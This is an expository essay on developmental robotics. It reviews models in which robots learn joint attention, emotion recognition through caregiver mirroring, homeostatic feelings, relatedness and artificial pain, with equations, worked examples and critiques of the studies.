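Once a robot has found a caregiver, her responses can teach it further social skills. *Reproducing Interaction Contingency Toward Open-Ended Development of Social Actions* (Sumioka, Yoshikawa and Asada, 2010) describes a simulation of how joint attention develops, in which two people attend to the same thing. A simulated robot sat across a table from a caregiver, and two objects moved between three spots. At first the robot looked around and moved its hands at random.

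The robot searched for contingencies with a measure based on transfer entropy, which is the extent to which knowing the present state of one process, y, improves the prediction of the next state of another, x′, beyond what its own present state x already tells:

T = Σ p(x′, x, y) log [p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x)].

Sumioka and his co-authors extended the measure to find cases where what the robot saw and did together predicted the outcome better than they did separately. For example, looking left is more likely to reveal an object if the caregiver is also looking left. When a combination stood out for long enough, the robot stored it as a new skill and began to use it. That combination's score then fell because the robot's action now followed from what it saw, and another combination could then stand out. The robot also began to track when it used the new skill, so it could learn what tended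 to happen afterwards.

In all ten runs, it acquired three skills in the same order. In the run that the paper describes in detail, it learned at step 4,504 to follow the caregiver's gaze, at step 37,838 to look back at her after following her gaze, and at step 43,078 to look back at her more generally. The last skill let it alternate its gaze between the caregiver and an object, as infants do after they have learned to follow a gaze. Earlier models either had this alternation built in or acquired it first.

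The simulation also suggests why infants who can follow a gaze at six months may not do it much. The robot rarely used this skill until it had learned to look back at the caregiver, because it could follow her gaze only when it was already looking at her.

In further runs, Sumioka and colleagues varied how often the caregiver looked at the robot after the two had attended to the same object. When she seldom did, the robot often failed to learn the usual way of looking back. Her behavior therefore affected the robot's development, although she followed a script. The order of the skills emerged from learning, but the designers had divided the world into a few discrete states and chosen the outcomes that mattered, namely seeing an object, the front of her face or her profile. They based these outcomes on infants' known preferences, so the robot's interest in faces was built in.

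### The mobile again, in 2025

Watson's mobile has become a standard test, usually with a ribbon tying one of the baby's limbs to it. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Watanabe and Taga in which one arm controlled the mobile. In response, 2-month-olds moved all four limbs more, 3-month-olds both arms, and 4-month-olds only the connected arm. Contingency thus seems to help infants learn about their own bodies as well as about other people, and they would need both to distinguish self from other.

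Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, addressed the problem without infomax control, which they consider impractical for a brain to compute. Their simulated infant has a small neural network that sends 600 muscle commands to four limbs and predicts what the mobile will do. The model also keeps a table of how interesting each level of activity is for each limb. A wrong prediction sets the interest to its maximum, and each correct one lowers it a little. The network learns to predict better, to move towards the most interesting activity and to stay near a normal level of movement, but it receives no reward for moving the mobile.

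In 20 simulated runs, the model came to move the connected limb more than the others, as 6-month-olds do. It also moved more when it controlled the mobile than when the researchers replayed the same stimulation independently of its movements. But it took over a minute to single out the connected limb, whereas infants seemed to do so within the first minute, and its behaviour varied much less than theirs. In one version of the test, the model moved more with the replayed stimulation for the first two minutes, which the researchers had not expected.

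They then ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the model at a time. When the network could no longer learn from its prediction errors, it never distinguished the connected limb from the others. Without its drive to explore, it also failed to do this and moved less overall. With almost no random variation in movement, the limbs moved too similarly for the model to tell which one was connected, and with too much, it lost control of them. Cutting the muscle commands from 600 to 50 made more runs fail. Removing the pull towards a normal activity level made little difference.

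Spisak and his co-authors suggest that infants may need similar mechanisms. The ablations show which mechanisms this model requires, but other models work without prediction. The paper describes one by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues in which a simulated baby repeats movements that produce an effect, and another by Kelso and Fuchs that treats baby and mobile as physically coupled moving systems, with no reward. Both account for the extra movement of the connected limb. Prediction might explain why some infants briefly move more when the experimenter disconnects the mobile, as if they expected it to respond, but studies do not find this burst consistently. Spisak's model produced it on average only when the mobile's movement was proportional to the limb's. It is still unclear which explanation is right, and whether infants are looking for contingencies at all.

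### Company without concern

Even if infants seek out what responds to them, this would not make them care about it. In Butko and Movellan's account, Baby-9 "did not necessarily care" that the robot was answering him; he only wanted to know whether it was, and would have been just as satisfied to learn that it was not.

The reward function gives the robot the same reward for being 99 percent sure that someone is there as for being 99 percent sure that it is alone. If the robot starts with a 1 percent estimate that someone is there, it is already almost certain that it is alone, and in an empty room it tends to stay that way. When a caregiver answers, the estimate rises through 50 percent, where entropy is highest, so the robot gets less reward than it would in an empty room until it is nearly certain that she is there.

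The controller also does not distinguish people from machines. Watson's babies smiled at a mobile, and Baby-9 was talking to a box. The detector would accept a voice assistant but miss a person too ill to answer. That would make it a poor guide to who deserves concern, though it may not matter much for finding a teacher, since most of what responds to a baby is human.

The controller could not respond to how anyone feels, because its one-bit microphone registers a laugh and a sob as the same event. Better sensors would let it tell them apart but would not make it favor either. A robot rewarded only for information would be rewarded more for pinching a child than for calling to it if pinching produced a more reliable response.

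Over the 43 seconds, Baby-9's calls became warmer as well as well timed, so he seems to have had something the model lacked. Movellan notes that he could imitate this warmth by tying the robot's tone of voice to its estimate, but that it did not emerge from the model as turn-taking had. The emotional side of the exchange must therefore have another source. Gergely and Watson looked for it in the caregiver's behavior, and built their biofeedback theory on the infant's sensitivity to contingency.

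## Caregiver mirroring as a teaching signal

A frightened baby can feel its fear and shows it on its face, but it has never seen that face. When it looks at a frightened adult, it sees raised eyebrows and a stretched mouth, which do not resemble the feeling. To catch fear from someone's expression, the baby needs a link between what it feels and what it sees. Psychologists call the general difficulty the correspondence problem. It is most acute for faces, since a baby can at least look at its own hands.

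Even adults who have used mirrors all their lives seem to have trouble judging their own expressions by feel. Medical Xpress (2012) reports an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a target expression while a computer program scored their accuracy. Those who could see their attempts improved over successive tries, while those who relied on feel got progressively worse. They were copying shapes, so this is not direct evidence about emotion, but it suggests that feeling a face move is a poor guide to how it looks.

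A baby cannot see its own face, so it needs another way to learn which expressions go with which feelings. Some psychologists think newborns can match other people's expressions from birth, which would largely solve this problem, but others have failed to find this ability. Alternatively, a caregiver who copies a baby's expression could give it a rough picture of its own face while it is having the feeling. If she does this often enough, the baby could learn what each expression means by associating it with the feeling it accompanies.

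### Intuitive parenting and social biofeedback

Hanuš and Mechthild Papoušek used the term "intuitive parenting" for the way adults adjust to a baby without planning to. Adults speak more slowly and at a higher pitch, bring their faces close, and imitate the baby's expressions, usually with exaggeration. This is convenient for a robot designer because a teacher who does these things spontaneously needs no instructions.

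*The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring* (Gergely and Watson, 1996) compares mirroring to biofeedback training, in which an adult watches a display of something she can barely sense, such as her heart rate, and gradually learns to sense and influence it. The paper proposes that the caregiver's face displays the baby's emotions, so the baby can learn to sense and influence them in the same way. The baby discovers that the display is about itself by detecting contingency, as Watson's 2-month-olds did with their mobiles.

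This claim is stronger than the correspondence problem requires, because on their view the baby does not at first know what it feels. Gergely's later summary, *The social construction of the subjective self*, describes the earliest emotional states as non-conscious. *Natural Pedagogy and Emotions* notes that the model assumes infants begin with a bias towards learning from stimulation outside the body. The mirrored expression then gives the baby a second representation of its state, which it can use to recognise the emotion and attribute it to itself. The baby would therefore learn about faces and about itself at the same time.

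Exaggeration matters because a mother who answered her baby's fear with a realistic fearful face would look frightened herself. Gergely and Watson say that parents "mark" their mirroring, for example by overdoing it, so that the baby does not take the expression for the parent's own emotion. They call this decoupling. Because the display depends on what the baby is doing, the baby connects it to its own state instead, which they call anchoring. The display also lacks the emotion's usual consequences, so nothing dangerous follows a mock-fearful face. Gergely and Watson think mirroring helps to calm the baby as well as inform it.

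They also describe two ways mirroring can go wrong. A parent may fail to mark her expression, so that the baby sees real fear, or she may mark an expression that doesn't match what the baby feels. Their claims about the effects on development are speculative, and nobody could ethically test them by assigning babies to parents who mirror badly, but an experimenter can choose how a robot's caregiver behaves.

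### The 2007 model

Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) implemented mirroring in a computer program in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*. The learner, which they called a robot, was a computer-graphics face, and the experimenter acted as its caregiver.

The robot's internal state has two values, pleasure and arousal. This follows the psychologist James Russell, who in 1980 arranged emotions in a circle using these two dimensions. Fear is low in pleasure and high in arousal, while contentment is the reverse. The designers decided which expression goes with each part of this space, so the robot does not have to learn which expression matches its state. As some justification for building this in, Watanabe and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Rosenstein and Oster on newborns, who make different faces for different tastes.

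A stripped-down version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how its parts work together. The state moves when something happens to the robot and otherwise drifts back to rest. The simplest relaxation equation with this behaviour is

x(t + 1) = x(t) + [u(t) − x(t)] / τ,

where x is the state, u is the state towards which the current stimulus pulls it (zero if there is no stimulus), and τ sets how slowly it moves. Let τ be 5, and suppose that the robot is at rest, at (0, 0), when something unpleasant and arousing pulls it towards (−0.8, 0.6). After one step the state is (−0.16, 0.12), and after two it is about (−0.29, 0.22). When the stimulus stops, the distress fades by a fifth at each step.

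The robot also needs to sort the faces it sees. Watanabe and colleagues used a self-organizing map for this, which is a grid of units that each store a pattern. For each training image, the unit with the closest pattern and its neighbours on the grid adjust their patterns slightly towards that image, so similar faces end up close together on the grid. The images don't need labels, but if the designers show the robot only a few clearly distinct kinds of face, they have largely separated the expressions in advance, and the robot only has to learn what each one means.

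It learns this by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together:

Δw = η × a × b,

where a is the activity of a unit in the face map, b is the activity of a unit that stands for an internal state, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the robot is distressed and the caregiver copies its expression. The unit for a distressed face has an activity of 0.9, the unit for the distressed state has 0.8, and η is 0.1. The connection grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, say from 0.20 to 0.272. A unit for smiling faces, which the same image activates at only 0.1, gains 0.008.

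After enough of these updates, seeing a facial expression can change the robot's state without any other input. For example, the robot might be in a mildly good mood, at (0.4, 0.1), when the caregiver looks distressed. The strongest connections lead from that face to (−0.8, 0.6), which replaces u in the relaxation equation. One step later the robot is at (0.16, 0.20), and after another step its pleasure is just below zero. The graphics face changes to match.

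This is emotional contagion as defined earlier, although Watanabe and colleagues call it "sympathy". The face changes through the internal state, so the model includes the step that Asada found missing in earlier robots.

Watanabe and colleagues report that, after learning, the robot used the caregiver's facial expressions to respond to the caregiver's state, and showed its own state on its face. But the caregiver was also the experimenter and knew what the robot was supposed to do, so this is weak evidence that the robot would understand a stranger's expressions.

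In the simplified version, the robot cannot distinguish its own pain from another's. A painful stimulus and a caregiver's pained face both enter the equation as u and can leave the robot at the same point, with no record of which one caused the feeling. Emotional empathy requires that record, so the robot does not achieve it.

The model also differs from the theory that inspired it. In Gergely and Watson's theory, a baby has to discover its own emotions through the caregiver, whereas Watanabe's robot starts with its pleasure and arousal available as numbers and learns only what other people's faces mean. Its learning rule also has no equivalent of marking. An exaggerated smile may help because the map is less likely to misclassify it, but the robot would learn in the same way from a smile that had nothing to do with the robot.

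### What a bad mirror would teach

Hebbian learning associates things that occur together. The robot has no other information about what a smile means, so it learns whatever pairing the caregiver supplies. If the caregiver always smiled when the robot was distressed and frowned when it was content, the robot would become distressed at a smile and content at a frown. It would have learned this pairing as well as a robot with a good caregiver learns the usual one, and its errors would show only when it interacted with someone else.

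Occasional mistakes by the caregiver do less harm, but how much they do also depends on how often the robot is distressed. Suppose the robot is content in 60 of 100 episodes and distressed in 40, and the caregiver smiles every time it is content but also, perhaps to cheer it up, in a quarter of the distressed episodes. The robot then sees 70 smiles, 60 of them (86 percent) while content, and learns roughly the right meaning. If it is instead content in 20 episodes and distressed in 80, the same caregiver smiles 20 times at its contentment and 20 times at its distress. Half of the smiles then accompany each state, so the robot doesn't learn to associate a smile with either one in particular.

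A caregiver's own moods would cause a further problem. On a bad day she may look miserable while the robot is content, and the rule would strengthen that pairing too. Marking could help, because a robot that learned only from exaggerated expressions would ignore most of those that reflected the caregiver's own feelings. An experimenter could give two copies of the robot the same moody caregiver, let one learn from every expression and the other only from marked ones, and compare their responses to new people. This would test whether exaggeration works as Gergely and Watson propose.

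### Robots that lead the game

Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a robot head built at MIT in the late 1990s, shows how much a designer can achieve without this kind of learning. According to Lim and Yalçin, it had no language but responded with emotionally appropriate posture, tone of voice and facial expressions. But Breazeal had designed the links between what Kismet perceived, its internal state and its expressions, so a caregiver had little chance to teach it a different meaning.

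Her next well-known robot, Leonardo, a furry creature about 75 centimetres tall with some sixty motors, did have to learn from people's faces. *Learning From and About Others* (Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2004) describes how it learned to imitate facial expressions by playing simple imitation games with a person. This approach tackles the correspondence problem directly, by matching another's face to the robot's own movements. Watanabe's model instead maps the face to a feeling without matching movements.

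The fullest case for the imitation game came from a group at Cergy, near Paris. The group started from a mathematical argument, which appears in *Imitation as a Communication Tool for Online Facial Expression Learning and Recognition* and again in *A Robot Learns the Facial Expressions Recognition and Face/Non-face Discrimination* (Boucenna, Gaussier and colleagues, 2014). If a baby learns to recognise expressions by linking what it sees to what it does and feels, its parents must imitate it. The baby cannot begin by imitating them, because it has not yet learned the link that imitation requires.

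In the group's experiments, a robot head made a set of standard expressions and a person copied them. Nobody told the robot what any expression was called. Its own internal state served as the label for whatever it saw. A later paper from the same laboratory gives the learning rule as

Δw = ε × VF × (IS − ISP),

where VF is the activity of a visual feature, IS is the robot's actual state, ISP is the state it predicts from what it sees, and ε is the learning rate. The bracket is a prediction error, so learning slows as the predictions improve, whereas the simple Hebbian rule keeps strengthening a connection for as long as the pairing recurs.

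The rule also shows why the person has to imitate the robot. For each feature, the prediction settles near the average of the states the robot was in when it saw that feature. Suppose the robot splits its time equally among five expressions. If the person ignores it, a downturned mouth appears equally often with all five, and the prediction settles near 0.2 for each, which is no better than guessing. If the person copies correctly 80 percent of the time and makes errors evenly, the prediction for a downturned mouth settles near 0.8 for sadness and 0.05 for each of the others.

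For the same reason, the robot does not need to be told where the face is. It examines small patches around corners and the ends of lines, which may belong to an eyebrow, a lip or a door frame behind the person. The door frame looks the same whatever the robot's emotional state, so predictions based on it stay at 0.2 and have little influence.

Some of the labels were wrong. Boucenna and his co-authors note that people took time to react and sometimes misread the robot's expression. Just after the robot changed its expression, the person would still be showing the previous one, so the robot would pair the old expression with its new state.

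A second version of the system used the rhythm of the game. It could learn the delay between two events from a single example, and this timing let it learn expressions robustly without tracking the face. The robot then learned to distinguish faces from other things. Butko's doll also used the timing of people's responses to label faces, but it did not learn expressions. Boucenna and colleagues concluded that infants may find it harder to recognise a face than an expression, and may learn to do so later, which is the reverse of the usual view. Newborns' preference for drawings of faces is some evidence against this, although they may prefer a rough pattern without being able to recognise a face.

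In a footnote, they caution that the game can involve only low-level resonance and perhaps sympathy, because the definition of empathy they follow requires that the two individuals are not confused with each other. The robot's "internal state" represented less than Watanabe's. It encoded which expression the robot was making and did not need to depend on anything good or bad that had happened to the robot.

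### The imitation game in 2025

The approach is still in use. In *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces*, D'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues (2025) had 18 people imitate a robot head called Ferdinand, which could look neutral, happy, sad, surprised or angry. They then switched roles, and Ferdinand tried to recognise and reproduce the person's expression. With the whole face in view, it was right 65 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the expression, after only about 25 learning steps, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

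The researchers then added an attention system that finds the part of the face whose movements match the sound of speech, mainly the mouth. When they restricted Ferdinand's view to the mouth during testing but not learning, average recognition fell from about 70 percent to 35 percent. When they restricted it during both, recognition fell only to about 45 percent. They compare the first result to people's difficulty in reading emotions behind masks and sunglasses. That result also shows that the robot's learning depended on the features it saw during mirroring.

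The percentages are best treated as approximate. The paper reports that each person imitated each of the five expressions five times, which would make 450 images for 18 people, but it gives the total as 250. It also does not say whether Ferdinand was tested on people it had not learned from, so its performance with strangers is unknown.

The work extends the 2014 study by testing how the field of view affects recognition. It uses the same teaching method and does not test whether a robot taught this way comes to share a feeling or treats anyone differently. The advantage of mirroring is that the meaning a robot learns refers to its own states. Accuracy is not a reason to prefer it, since ordinary face-reading software can learn from labelled photographs.

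Mirroring can also teach a robot about itself. In *Calibrate My Smile* (2019), people mimicked a robot's expressions, and the robot used what it saw to learn which emotions its own face conveyed. It could then generate a face for any emotion, and people recognised the results. This resembles Gergely and Watson's idea that a baby learns about itself from the caregiver's face. But the robot can learn this way only if it already has some way of reading human expressions, which Watanabe's robot and the Cergy robots had to acquire.

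### Borrowing someone else's feelings about a toy

Once a robot can recognize emotion in a face or a tone of voice, it can use other people's emotions to learn about things. Babies do this when they check a parent's expression before approaching something new, which psychologists call social referencing.

Lim and Yalçin describe how Breazeal's group taught Leonardo that a Cookie Monster toy was "bad" and a Big Bird toy "good". People spoke to the robot in the tone adults use with babies, and it attached the resulting positive or negative feeling to its memory of the toy. The group took this mechanism from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's idea of somatic markers, bodily feelings that become associated with things and guide later choices. *Mirroring* describes a similar extension of the imitation game, which it calls "double mirroring". The person first acts as a mirror so that the robot learns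 to recognise expressions. The robot then adjusts its behaviour to the emotions the person shows.

These robots learn something useful about the toy from another's emotion. A robot that avoids Cookie Monster because a person sounded alarmed is protecting itself, and would have no reason to keep the toy away from the person. Since the person decides which toys are good, she could just as easily teach it to avoid Big Bird.

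In all these systems, the meaning comes from the person's reactions, and the robot's own states have little to do with its needs. Lim and Okuno's 2015 robot combined mirroring with its own physical states.

### A simulated caregiver

Experiments with human caregivers are slow, and no two sessions are alike. A simulated caregiver could repeat the same session thousands of times. Vaculinova and Hoffmann took a step toward this in 2026. They recorded an actor in a motion-capture suit as she held and caressed a newborn-sized doll, in eight scenes of up to 40 seconds, and replayed her movements on a simulated woman holding a simulated infant. The program records what the infant would see and feel.

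Mirroring works only if the infant can see the caregiver's face at the right moments, which researchers can measure in the simulator. In a scene where she holds the infant away from her, face to face, her head and upper body are consistently in its view. Researchers could compare such scenes with close holds, or blur the infant's vision to match its age, to work out how many chances a baby gets to pair a feeling with a face. Vaculinova and Hoffmann have not yet analysed the visual data in detail. Their scenes are also staged, so researchers would need recordings of real families to learn how often these chances arise in daily life.

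The simulator cannot yet test mirroring itself. The model does not include facial expressions or emotions, the infant is passive, and the caregiver repeats her recorded movements whatever the infant does. Watson and Movellan's experiment with the box-headed robot used this kind of replay as its unresponsive control. Vaculinova and Hoffmann list caregivers and infants that react to each other as future work. With a responsive caregiver who had an expressive face, researchers could vary how often she mirrored, how much she exaggerated and how often she mirrored incorrectly, and see when learning failed.

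The simulator's treatment of touch is more advanced. The newborn model has about three thousand touch sensors, and the program labels each contact as coming from the infant itself, the caregiver or the surroundings. The researchers checked the contacts by covering the actor in paint and seeing where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulation had detected most of them but missed touches to the head. The simplified version of Watanabe's model had no such label for pain. In the simulator, one learner could receive the label while another inferred the source from its own movements and sensations. Comparing the two would show how much of the self-other distinction a designer needs to supply.

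## Giving the robot feelings of its own: bodily needs, touch and pain

A robot can catch someone's distress only if it can be distressed itself. The Cergy robots hardly could, since their internal state only recorded which face they were making. Other researchers therefore start with the robot's own condition. Lim and Yalçin explain why with a familiar reproach: how could you understand how I feel if you've never felt it yourself?

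Lim and Yalçin start from Damasio's view that feelings express how well or badly a body is doing. A newborn cries when hunger, cold or wetness threatens its homeostasis, the process that keeps a body's internal conditions within survivable limits. In a robot, a low battery could stand for hunger, and overheated motors for being too hot.

In a machine, such a state can be as simple as a variable x with a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Its distress is the distance by which x lies outside them:

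d = max(0, L − x, x − U).

Suppose a robot's motor should run between 10 and 60 degrees, and distress is measured as the number of degrees outside that range. Distress is then 0 at 40 degrees and 15 at 75. If the robot's intrinsic reward is the fall in distress, cooling the motor from 75 to 65 degrees earns it 10, while cooling from 50 to 40 earns nothing.

A Roomba vacuum cleaner works much like this when it returns to its charger, and few people think it has feelings. Lim and Yalçin ask what separates a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about its low battery. Part of their answer is a central hub modelled on the insula, a brain region that monitors the body's condition and seems to help turn it into feeling. Either a low battery or a stuck wheel would make the hub register "bad" and switch on the same red light or slow the robot down.

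The hub is useful whether or not the robot feels anything. A designer who connects five kinds of trouble directly to four responses needs 20 links, but only nine if they all pass through one variable. The hub also reduces what the robot has to learn. Once it links a frightened voice to "bad", it doesn't have to learn separately how the voice relates to its battery, wheels and motors. Lim and Yalçin accept that a programmed table of troubles and responses would presumably still not feel anything.

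Tetsuya Ogata and Shigeki Sugano built WAMOEBA, a robot with artificial hormones, at Waseda in the 1990s. The robot's condition changed its hormone levels, and each level affected several aspects of its behaviour at once, much as adrenaline affects both the heart and the pupils. The designers had fixed these links in advance.

Lim and Okuno's 2015 robot learned some of the links between its internal states and tones of voice from a caregiver. It was in a state of "flourishing" or "distress" depending on its battery or temperature, and people spoke to it in the tones adults use with babies, such as approval and comfort. The robot moved and vocalized in time with them while it built a statistical model of the voices that went with each state. Watanabe's robot learned from faces in the same way, but the labels for Lim and Okuno's robot came from its own physical condition, which could actually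 deteriorate.

This is an odd lesson, though, because people use a comforting voice to respond to distress, not to express it. Soothing speech tends to be slow and soft, as sad speech often is, so a robot that has learned to connect comfort with its own distress may also respond to a sad adult. The same association could make it distressed when somebody tries to calm it.

### Needing company

A low battery gives a robot a reason to look for a charger, but not for a person. Antoine Hiolle, Lola Cañamero and their colleagues gave a robot a reason to look for a person by using a different variable, arousal. They put Sony's robot dog, AIBO, on a children's play mat. New sights raised its arousal, and when there were too many of them it called for its caregiver, who could comfort it or leave it to cope. Once its arousal fell, it went back to exploring. This resembles what psychologists call attachment,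 in which a child uses a parent as a base to explore from and return to.

A 2012 study compared a "needy" robot, which called often, with a more independent one. Adults gave the needy robot more care and liked it better. A robot's need can therefore draw care from people, which would help a robot that has to learn from a caregiver. However, the robot's arousal depends on what the caregiver does for it, not on her own state.

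In a model by Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada (2013), in *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child*, the caregiver's feelings do count. Their agent, a cartoon baby on a laptop screen, has a need for "relatedness", a sense of being close to someone. Its emotional state e consists of arousal and pleasure, and it estimates the same two values for the caregiver from her face, using a mapping it learned by having her imitate it. The similarity of the two states is their inner product (arousal times arousal, plus pleasure times pleasure), and relatedness grows with it:

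rel(t) = (1 − μ) rel(t − 1) + ν sim(t),

where μ sets how fast an old bond fades and ν how fast shared emotion builds it. Relatedness adds to the agent's pleasure. It also controls emotional contagion, which is rel × e(other), so the agent catches more from someone it is close to. And it controls the stress the agent suffers when sharing fails:

stress = rel × exp(−σ × sim).

Suppose the robot and its caregiver both have an arousal of 0.5 and a pleasure of 0.6, which gives a similarity of 0.61, and σ is 2. If their relatedness is 0.8, stress is about 0.24. If the caregiver's face then goes blank, her estimated arousal and pleasure drop to zero, as does the similarity, and stress rises to 0.8. With a near-stranger, whose relatedness is 0.1, the same blank face raises stress only from 0.03 to 0.1.

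Ogino and colleagues tested this with a version of the still-face experiment, in which a parent who has been playing with a baby suddenly stops responding. An experimenter played with the agent for two minutes, waving a red object and laughing, then kept a blank face for two minutes, then played again. The agent reacted badly to the blank face, as infants do. This shows that the equations work with a real face in front of the camera, but it is weak evidence about infants, because the modellers had written the rule that a failure to share causes stress into the model.

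In the model's equations, shared misery can build relatedness just as shared joy does, because two negative numbers have a positive product, and the agent finds relatedness pleasant. The agent's pleasure also rises when its action seems to please the caregiver, but her pleasure isn't part of the reward from which it learns what to do. That reward consists of her arousal, its own arousal and their relatedness. The agent therefore learns to keep her excited and in tune with it, which is often good for a baby and its mother but isn't the same as wanting her to be well. The "need" also has no upper limit, so the agent always gains from more closeness, unlike a robot that stops looking for its charger once its battery is full.

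### How pleasant and unpleasant become joy, anger and fear

These robots begin with one or two dimensions of feeling, but people distinguish many emotions. After observing infants, the psychologist Katharine Bridges proposed in 1932 that newborns feel only a general excitement, which divides first into distress and delight, and later into more specific emotions such as anger and affection. Other psychologists think the basic emotions are innate.

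*Touch and Emotion* (Horii, Nagai and Asada, 2013) presents a neural network that divides emotions in roughly this way. Horii's doctoral thesis, *Emotion Development and Interaction based on Multimodal Predictive Coding* (2018), describes a later version that rests on two assumptions about infancy.

The first assumption is that touch carries emotional value from the start. Human skin contains some nerve fibres that signal pain and others that respond to slow stroking, at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second. Both kinds reach brain regions involved in emotion, so a baby may not have to learn that a pinch is bad and a caress is good. Touch made up 30 to 60 percent of the interaction between infant and caregiver in one study cited by the 2013 paper. The second assumption is that perception sharpens gradually. Infants' eyesight improves over the first six months, and their ability to tell pitches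 apart is still improving at twelve months.

An experimenter played a caregiver in front of a camera, a microphone and a patch of soft artificial skin, acting out joy, surprise, anger, disgust, sadness, fear and a neutral state. The researchers reduced each picture of the face to 20 numbers, each recording of the syllable "Maa" to 20 numbers describing its pitch, and each touch to nine numbers, including how long it lasted and how hard it was. They combined these into 925 examples.

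In every example, the face, voice and touch matched. Joy came with a stroke, which the researchers marked as positive. Anger and disgust came with a pinch and fear with a pat, which they marked as negative. Surprise and the neutral state came with a plain touch and sadness with a weak pat, which they marked as neither.

The network consists of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has a visible layer that receives the input and a hidden layer that summarises it, and it learns by trying to reconstruct the input from the summary. A hidden unit in the sensory part of the network switches on with probability

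p(hⱼ = 1) = g(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ / σᵢ²), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here vᵢ is an input, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to the unit, and bⱼ is the unit's bias. The variance σᵢ² represents how blurred the input is. With a single input of 0.5, a connection of 0.4 and no bias, the unit switches on with a probability of 0.55 when the variance is 1 and 0.88 when it is 0.1. The same face or voice therefore affects the unit more when it is less blurred.

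All variances started at 1, and learning adjusted them. Early on, the network's reconstruction of one smiling face looked like an angry one. Later, its reconstructions resembled the originals.

Three such machines, for sight, hearing and touch, pass their summaries to a fourth, whose 20 hidden units form the "emotion layer". Two more units register whether a touch was positive or negative. Training adjusts the emotion layer until it can predict those two units, and does not use the names of the seven emotions.

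Horii then examined which examples produced similar activity in the emotion layer. At first they were mixed together. By step 5,000 the positive and negative examples had separated, and by step 10,000 individual emotions had formed their own clusters. This is the order that Bridges described. He measured the separation with a score that divides the distance between categories by the spread within them. It rose from 0.021 at the start to 0.039 halfway and 0.082 at the end. The scores are low partly because his formula also multiplies the spread by the number of examples in each category, so the nearly fourfold increase is more informative than the scores themselves.

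### Removing touch and removing growth

Horii's ablation compared four versions of the network, one with both assumptions, two with only one of them, and one with neither. He removed the value of touch by disconnecting the positive and negative units. The network still received readings from the artificial skin, but nothing marked a pinch as negative. He removed the sharpening by fixing the variances at a small value from the start, as if the infant had been born with mature senses.

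Only the full network separated the examples well, both by value (positive, negative or neutral) and by emotion (seven in all), and Horii reports significant differences between versions (p < 0.001). When touch had value but perception did not sharpen, the positive and negative examples still formed groups, but the seven emotions separated only weakly. When touch had no value, the examples did not group by value, with or without sharpening. Horii suggests that faces and voices are too ambiguous on their own. For example, the experimenter's joyful and angry "Maa" were both short and loud. Similarly, in the 2013 version, without the value of touch, pleasant and unpleasant emotions were mixed up, and examples of a single emotion fell into several clusters.

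Part of the result for touch follows from the training. A network trained to predict whether a touch was positive or negative will sort its examples that way, and nothing in the training of a network without that task would make it do the same. The separation into seven emotions is more interesting because the network had no labels for them. But joy was the only emotion with a positive touch, so the touch's value was enough to identify it.

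The other half of the ablation changes two things at once. The full network started with blurred senses and could fit each variance to its input, while the comparison network started with sharp senses and could not adjust its variances. The benefit may come from the adjustment, in which case the result would not support developmental staging. Testing a network that started with sharp senses but could adjust its variances would separate the two effects.

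Horii compares the network without touch value to people with congenital insensitivity to pain. He cites a study by Danziger and colleagues in which such patients tended to underrate other people's pain. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that one's own pain matters for recognising someone else's. The comparison with the network is loose, because these patients can still enjoy a caress, while the ablation removed the value of pleasant touch as well as unpleasant touch.

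The caregiver in the data is also unusual, because she pinches the baby when she is angry or disgusted and the baby always shares her feelings. Real parents stroke a frightened child, so the baby would feel pleasant touch while in a bad state, and a network trained on such data might learn different categories. In any case, the network learns to sort the caregiver's expressions. Horii assumes that these evoke the same emotion in the infant, so the model does not explain emotional contagion.

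In *Deep Emotion*, Hieida, Horii and Nagai (2018) describe a three-layer model of emotion for an agent. The first layer quickly evaluates the body and the surroundings, the second corrects this evaluation from memory, and the third predicts what will happen and chooses actions by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward when the first layer's output stays close to its recent average, which they call "mood". In a simulation of a mother and infant, distinct emotional states emerged in the part of the network that chooses actions.

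This is a form of homeostasis in which the target mood can drift, whereas the limits on a battery's charge depend on what the robot needs to keep running. An agent that had been miserable for long enough would be rewarded for staying miserable, so the model explains why sudden changes are unwelcome better than why distress is bad.

In a more recent simulation of how two agents could come to agree on their emotions, each agent received sights, sounds and simulated signals from its own body, and the two negotiated shared names for the resulting states. Their emotion categories became clearer and more alike than those of agents that did not communicate. But they agreed mostly on the names, and much less in how they represented what they perceived, so two robots could both say "afraid" without being in similar states.

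### Artificial pain

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics* (2019), Asada hypothesized that a nervous system for pain is a key component in giving robots conscious minds. The robot would first need to feel pain itself. A mirror system would then let it respond to another's pain as it responds to its own, and help it form a concept of itself and of others. Empathy would develop from this, followed by morality and ethics. In the workshop version, *Artificial Pain*, Asada contrasts this approach with current AI based on deep learning, which he thinks has reached a limit where consciousness is concerned.

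The robot Asada has in mind is Affetto, an android in the form of a small child. CiNet lists his 2015 paper with Hisashi Ishihara on an air-powered upper body for Affetto that can move in 22 independent ways. In February 2020, Asada described Affetto's sense of touch at a scientific meeting in Seattle. According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, sensors in soft artificial skin could detect both a gentle touch and a painful thump, and his group had connected them to a robot that could then signal emotions.

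Affetto thus begins the first step, since its sensors distinguish two kinds of contact and its face responds to them. Asked about the work in Genetic Literacy Project's *This robotic face will wince if you hit it* (2020), Damasio distinguishes a robot that reacts predictably to a thump, as Affetto does, from one that can approximate an internal feeling. If a wince runs straight from sensor to face, there is no state in between for anyone else's pain to evoke. WAMOEBA's hormones come closer to such a state, although WAMOEBA had no skin that could tell a caress from a blow.

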